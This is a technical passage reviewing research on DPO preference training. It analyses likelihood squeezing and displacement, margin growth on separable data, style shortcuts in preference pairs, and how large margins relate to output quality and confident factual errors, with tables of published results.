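Squeezing is a reason to train on responses that the policy itself generated. These responses are more likely under the policy than text from people or other models, so lowering the probability of one is less likely to concentrate probability on the single most likely output. Ren and Sutherland suggest this partly explains why DPO works better on a policy's own outputs.

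They also propose a way to get the same benefit from existing data: fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely at first. They compared it with standard fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, using two epochs of fine-tuning in each case and then identical DPO training. The win rates of the new procedure over the standard one were:

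| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new procedure was slightly behind before DPO and ahead after it, as the theory predicts. The other tracked responses also lost probability more slowly. The size of the gain varies considerably between judges.

The refusal experiment shows the limit of this advice. All its pairs came from the policy, yet displacement was severe, because a model that usually refuses tends to produce two similar refusals. Pairs with more varied responses, which came from several other models and had human labels, caused no displacement. Sampling from the policy yields rejected responses that are more likely under it, which reduces squeezing, but it can also make the two responses more alike, which favours displacement. Together, the two theories imply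 that pairs should contain responses that are likely under the policy and clearly different from each other.

Razin and colleagues show that training on one preference pair can also lower the probability of another prompt's preferred answer, most obviously when the pair rejects that same answer. Such pairs can still be separable because their prompts differ, and neither pair's CHES score accounts for this interaction.

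### One gradient, two descriptions

Sasaki and Sato, defending the margin account, reply that the two accounts describe the same training dynamics. Likelihood displacement describes how an update changes probabilities, while their max-margin result describes how it changes parameters. Under their linear approximation, a parameter change d changes log π(y_w) by v_w·d and Δ by (v_w − v_l)·d, so d determines both changes.

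Their measurements help explain why similar responses are risky. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in a typical v_w − v_l were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% in the gradient for supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to tokens that the two responses share, whose contributions cancel. Write v_w = q + a and v_l = q + b, where q is the shared part. The margin depends only on a − b, but for a single pair the initial change in log π(y_w) is proportional to

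(q + a)·(a − b).

The shared part, q, cancels out of the margin but still affects each response's probability. If q is large and a − b points against it, both responses lose probability while the margin grows.

Limiting the margin therefore limits displacement, because a smaller d changes every probability less, but the limit has to be tight. In the bag-of-words example, the preferred response loses probability once the margin passes 1.27 nats, whereas label smoothing with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1 sets a target margin of 29.4 nats.

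## What real training runs show about separability, margins and output quality

The rival views differ on whether real runs rank nearly all their training pairs correctly, so that margins can grow without limit. They also differ on whether large margins make a model's outputs worse.

### How many training pairs a run ranks correctly

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on which response was better. On such data, even a perfect model of people's preferences would match only 73% to 84% of individual votes, depending on how much the disagreement varies from pair to pair. A model that matches a larger share of the votes it was trained on has memorised some of them.

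Training accuracy on chat data can stay within that range. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports DPO runs on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each lasting 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. In one version of the data, a language model had judged responses from many models. In the other, every preferred response came from one model and every rejected response from a smaller one. The share of pairs with a positive reward margin was about 1.27 times as high in the second version. Since no share can exceed 100%, the average for the judged data was at most about 79%, so the typical run had not separated it.

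Preference pairs are easier to fit when the answers have been verified. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on 11,600 mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and tracked 50 hard training examples. After about one pass through the data, the model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 82% to 98% of the tracked examples, depending on the random seed. When trained on 7,000 grade-school problems, it did so for all 50 tracked examples after 1.7 passes.

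### Which pairs carry the gradient

If a run is approaching the max-margin direction, a few support pairs should supply most of the gradient. To test this, Sasaki and Sato trained on 1,000 pairs and summed each pair's gradient weight, σ(−βΔ), over training. The table shows the share of the total that came from the 10% of pairs with the largest sums, which would be 10% if all pairs had equal weight.

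| Model | Data | After epoch 1 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100), 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100), 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2), 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2), 43.8% (epoch 3) |

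The larger models got as far in three epochs as GPT-2 did in 1,000. They also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

The jump in the second epoch is surprisingly large for a running total. Every weight starts at ½ and cannot exceed 1. If Llama's weights averaged ½ throughout the first epoch, the top tenth's share of the total would reach only 26%, even if those pairs had weights of 1 for the whole second epoch and all other pairs had weights of 0. Either the first-epoch weights averaged less than 0.2, as a running share of 42% would require, or the figures for the larger models are shares of each epoch's weight.

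Weight also concentrates on a few pairs when no model can separate the data. Suppose that a tenth of the pairs have contradictory labels and keep a weight of ½, while the rest have a reward margin of 3 and a weight of 0.047. The contradictory tenth holds 54% of the total weight, about the same as in the Llama run. The measurements show that easy pairs lose most of their weight within a few epochs, which both accounts predict.

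A separate calculation gives more direct evidence of separability, though only for 100 pairs. Let u be the max-margin direction, with length 1 and smallest margin γ, and let s be the number of support pairs. Each support pair has a margin of exactly γ, so their margins add up to sγ. This sum is also the inner product of u with the sum of the support pairs' difference vectors. It therefore cannot exceed the length of that summed vector, which is at most √(sλ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between difference vectors. Hence

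s ≤ λ/γ².

Sasaki and Sato evaluated the bound using the direction in which training moved the parameters. Out of 100 pairs, at most 14 are support pairs for GPT-2 Small and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium. The calculation works only if that direction gives every pair a positive margin in the linear approximation, so these 100 pairs are separable in that approximation, as one would expect with over 100 million parameters.

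### Data that style alone can separate

A model can separate its data without memorising anything if a superficial feature predicts the labels. This can easily happen when all preferred responses come from one model and all rejected ones from another. Developers build pairs this way because it saves the cost of a judge, and the Olmo 3 developers used such pairs alongside judged data.

Curci and colleagues calculate how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label. Let the two models show the feature independently, with probabilities p_c for the preferred response and p_r for the rejected one, where p_c is the larger. Someone who always picks the response with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right with probability

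p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

With p_c = 0.8 and p_r = 0.3, this is 75%, and collecting more pairs does not lower it. Averaging over all prompts can also hide the problem. If the difference is +0.6 on mathematics prompts and −0.6 on an equal number of chat prompts, the feature looks useless overall, but a model that takes the prompt into account can use it to reach 80% accuracy on each kind.

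Several features together can do much better. On grade-school mathematics prompts, Curci and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to eleven formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. On held-out prompts, its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random preferred response above a random rejected one, was 83% for a pair of Olmo 2 models and 100% for another pair. They included the second pair to show how extreme the bias can become.

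An AUROC of 100% means that, up to rounding, a reward model with eleven weights separates the data completely, even though by Cover's result eleven weights can typically separate only about 22 randomly labelled pairs. New pairs from the same two models are just as easy to separate, so the held-out loss would keep falling as the margins grew. It would never show the rise that is usually taken as a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop training.

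### Measured margins under DPO and IPO

The most extensive margin measurements come from Xu and colleagues. Their main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on the same 500 competition mathematics problems as the label-noise runs. They used low-rank adapters, AdamW at a learning rate of 2 × 10^(−5) with cosine decay, and batches of four pairs. They set β for DPO and τ for IPO to 0.1. After 2,000 steps, or 16 passes through the data, DPO's average margin was 1,540 nats, while IPO's fluctuated around its target of 5.

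They repeated the comparison on six other models:

| Model | Final margin, DPO | Final margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |

The paper gives the length of these six runs as 1,000 steps in one place and 3,000 in another, so the margins are unreliable for estimating growth rates. All of them leave out the reference term. But the difference between the two losses appears in every model and is far larger than any plausible error.

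Results from a much smaller dataset fit the theory less well. Xu and colleagues also trained on 30 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, for 3,000 steps, or 400 passes through the data. An 8-billion-parameter model should separate so small a set easily, yet DPO's margin ended at only 15 nats. They note that the starting model could solve almost none of the problems, but the theory doesn't explain why that would limit the margin, since DPO trains on previously collected solutions and the margin equation has no term for the model's ability to find one.

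### Is the growth logarithmic?

If each pair is treated on its own, the margin in Xu and colleagues' main run is too large to come from the logarithmic growth in the one-pair solution, although they read the run as confirming that growth. At Δ = 1,540 and β = 0.1, the reward margin is 154 and the pair's gradient weight is about 10^(−67). Under the one-pair equation, reaching that margin would take about 10^69 units of time. Something else must have raised the margins, and there are three candidates.

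The first is the starting margin, which the measurements include because they omit the reference term. In another of the paper's experiments, average margins were already 80 to 106 nats before training in three of four settings. In the main experiment, however, IPO's result suggests that the average starting margin was near zero. If the run used the reference term as in the paper's definition of the loss, IPO should bring the measured margin to its target plus the starting value, and it ended near the target of 5.

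Adam is another possible explanation, since it keeps taking full-sized steps as gradients shrink. But by the earlier estimate for linear models, Adam's constant ε slows growth once the smallest reward margin reaches about 18, which is 184 nats at β = 0.1. Adam alone therefore does not easily explain an average of 1,540 nats.

The remaining explanation is that pairs affect each other's margins through shared parameters, and there is direct evidence for this. The norm of DPO's gradient averaged about 20 over the 2,000 steps, compared with about 1.5 for supervised fine-tuning. If every pair's weight had been near 10^(−67), the norm would have been practically zero. Some pairs must therefore have remained hard, and the updates for them also raised the margins of the easy pairs. Updates for other pairs can also lower a margin. In a standard DPO run on the larger mathematics set, the margins of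 4 of the 50 tracked examples rose above 100 nats and then fell back below that level, although a pair's own gradient never lowers its margin.

An average margin of 1,540 therefore does not show that the run had separated its data. The theorems on separable data concern the smallest margin, which could still have been close to zero.

The shape of the curve is weak evidence too. The fitted solution explained 85% of the variance in the margin over time (R² = 0.85). A plain logarithmic curve, a·log t + b, scores about as well on data that follow quite different laws, even with no noise:

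| True growth of the margin | R² of the fitted logarithmic curve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to t | 0.75 |
| Proportional to √t | 0.89 |
| Proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far, with cosine decay | 0.88 |

These values assume continuous measurement. With 40 equally spaced measurements, even the straight line has a value of 0.84. The last row matters most because, under Adam, the margin may change at a speed roughly proportional to the learning rate, in which case cosine decay would flatten the curve whatever the loss function.

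The fitted coupling of β/4.4 raises another problem. It implies that a logarithmic curve gains 44 nats each time the number of steps grows by a factor of e, or 132 nats between steps 100 and 2,000. The margin would therefore have had to exceed 1,400 nats by step 100 to reach 1,540 nats by step 2,000.

Xu and colleagues compared logarithmic and linear fits only in shorter runs, which had 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt and six measurements each. The logarithmic curve fitted better with 4 responses (0.83 against 0.62) and with 16 (0.62 against 0.43), while the linear one fitted better with 8. With two responses, the case the theory describes, the margin rose from 11 nats at step 50 to 156 at step 300. The margin grew 14-fold while the number of steps grew 6-fold, whereas logarithmic growth slows down. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with logarithmic growth but not conclusive.

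### Margins and instruction following

If large margins harm a model's outputs, limiting them should help. Xu and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback, with five random seeds per method, and scored them on the instruction-following test IFEval:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1% | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| DPO | 65.1% | 60.6% | 71.9% |
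| Conservative DPO (with label smoothing) | 64.1% | 59.8% | 70.6% |
| IPO | 64.2% | 59.7% | 70.3% |
| SimPO | 66.5% | 60.9% | 73.9% |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 66.8% | 61.4% | 76.5% |

Label smoothing lowered DPO's score by 1.0 point on average and raised SimPO's by 1.1. IPO, which keeps margins smallest, also scored below DPO on every model and barely above supervised fine-tuning. These results do not fit a general rule that smaller margins give better outputs.

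These runs may have been too short for DPO's margins to do harm. This explanation is simpler than the one Xu and colleagues suggest, which is that the frozen reference model already bounds the margins, so smoothing only removes useful gradient. Their own theorem and measurements indicate that the reference model does not bound them.

The gain from smoothing SimPO is uncertain. Its p-values are 0.013 on Ministral, 0.047 on Qwen and 0.36 on DeepSeek, so only the Ministral result remains significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The smoothed version also used a target-margin constant of 0.5, while the paper lists 1.0 for ordinary SimPO, so smoothing may not be the only difference between them.

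The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.13 between margin and accuracy on AIME, which is weak evidence either way on whether large margins are harmful. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 points. Xu and colleagues also report that accuracy peaked at margins of 10 to 30 nats and then declined, a pattern that can produce a correlation near zero even when large margins are harmful.

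In another experiment, Xu and colleagues allowed more drift by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, as in TR-DPO. The best accuracy at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones was 50% with a frozen reference, 68% with a replacement every 2,000 steps and 73% with one every 200 steps. SimPO, which has no reference model, reached 75%. Allowing more drift seemed to help, but the test compares the policy's own probabilities, while DPO trains their change relative to the reference model. Methods that weaken or remove the reference therefore train more directly for what the test measures.

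### Shortcuts and benchmark scores

Data that a model can separate by style gave large margins and poor benchmark results. Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on two kinds of preference data and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. Training on judged responses from many models raised the average from 38.75% to 43.55%. Training on responses from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average across the pairs, although it gave higher reward margins and training accuracy. They call this reward hacking because the training reward rises without a matching improvement on benchmarks.

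Large margins may not be the cause of poor output quality. If the labels mainly distinguish two writing styles, even a policy trained to a margin of 5 nats learns to prefer one style rather than better answers. IPO or label smoothing would limit how strongly the policy prefers that style but would not remove the preference.

Varying the source of the responses addresses the labels themselves. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, sorted into three tiers of ability, and always preferred the response from the higher tier. Compared with the average fixed pair, the gain from training rose for three of the four models they tested:

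| Trained model | Fixed pair, average | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Besides changing the number of models, Curci and colleagues assigned the tiers by benchmark scores instead of model size, so the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses may also have changed.

### Output quality at increasing drift

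The best-known evidence that DPO can over-optimize comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024), which plots win rates against KL divergence from the reference model for DPO, IPO and a hinge-type loss. Win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, often before the end of the first epoch. Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs show the same pattern under every loss they tried, including losses with a finite target margin.

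These curves show that too much training harms outputs, but they don't show that large margins cause the harm, because the margin, the KL divergence and the number of updates all increase together in an ordinary run. Outputs also get worse under IPO, which stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches its target. This is evidence that large margins aren't the only cause.

KL divergence alone does not determine output quality either. Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, comparing methods at several values of β and using a separate preference model as judge. They report that setting β separately for each preference pair gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and win rate than periodically replacing the reference model.

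### Confident errors on factual questions

Overconfidence could also do harm that win rates don't measure. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026, not the group behind χPO) counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions, defined as wrong answers to which the model gives a geometric mean probability per token of at least 0.95. Across five model families, instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as their base models.

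Preference training accounts for only part of that increase. For one 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published every stage of training, the counts were:

| Stage | Confident errors |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 |
| DPO | 621 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 852 |

The count rose by the largest proportion during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference pairs. DPO then multiplied it by 2.4. Both the data and the loss changed at each stage, so this comparison doesn't show whether growing margins caused the increase under DPO.

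A more controlled experiment kept the data fixed. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten epochs, once with ordinary DPO and once with a limit on the reward margin. The limited loss is

−log σ(min(βΔ, M)),

where M is at most 3.8 and is lower when the reference model is uncertain about the first token of its answer. Like the clip in χPO, the limit gives the loss a finite minimiser on separable data. At β = 0.1, the highest limit corresponds to a Δ of 38 nats. The results on the factual questions were:

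| Epoch | Confident errors, DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Confident errors, limited | Accuracy, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,615 | 47.8% | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

This is the clearest evidence here that continued margin growth does harm, because the two runs differ only in the limit on the margin. However, the limit also stops updates on pairs that have reached it, so the limited run changes the model less. Any method that reduced the total amount of training might also have protected accuracy.

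Stopping DPO early would have prevented most of its extra confident errors. At epoch 10, the limited loss produces 657 fewer confident errors than DPO. Stopping DPO after one epoch produces 507 fewer than continuing to epoch 10, with the same accuracy as the limited loss. The limit therefore prevents 150 more confident errors than early stopping does.

Huang and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem that DPO drives Δ to infinity and, with it, the gap between the two highest-scoring first tokens of an answer. The claim about Δ agrees with the results on separable data, but the claim about the gap does not follow, because Δ can grow without limit when only the rejected response becomes less likely, and the factual questions were not among the training pairs. The measured first-token gap did rise, from 3.6 before training to 4.5 after ten epochs, but between epochs 8 and 10 it rose while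 the number of confident errors fell by 272.

The harm also varied between tasks and models. After ten epochs of ordinary DPO, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.9 points, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics did not change. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in the first-token gap under DPO, and it made about 3% more confident errors with the limit than without it.
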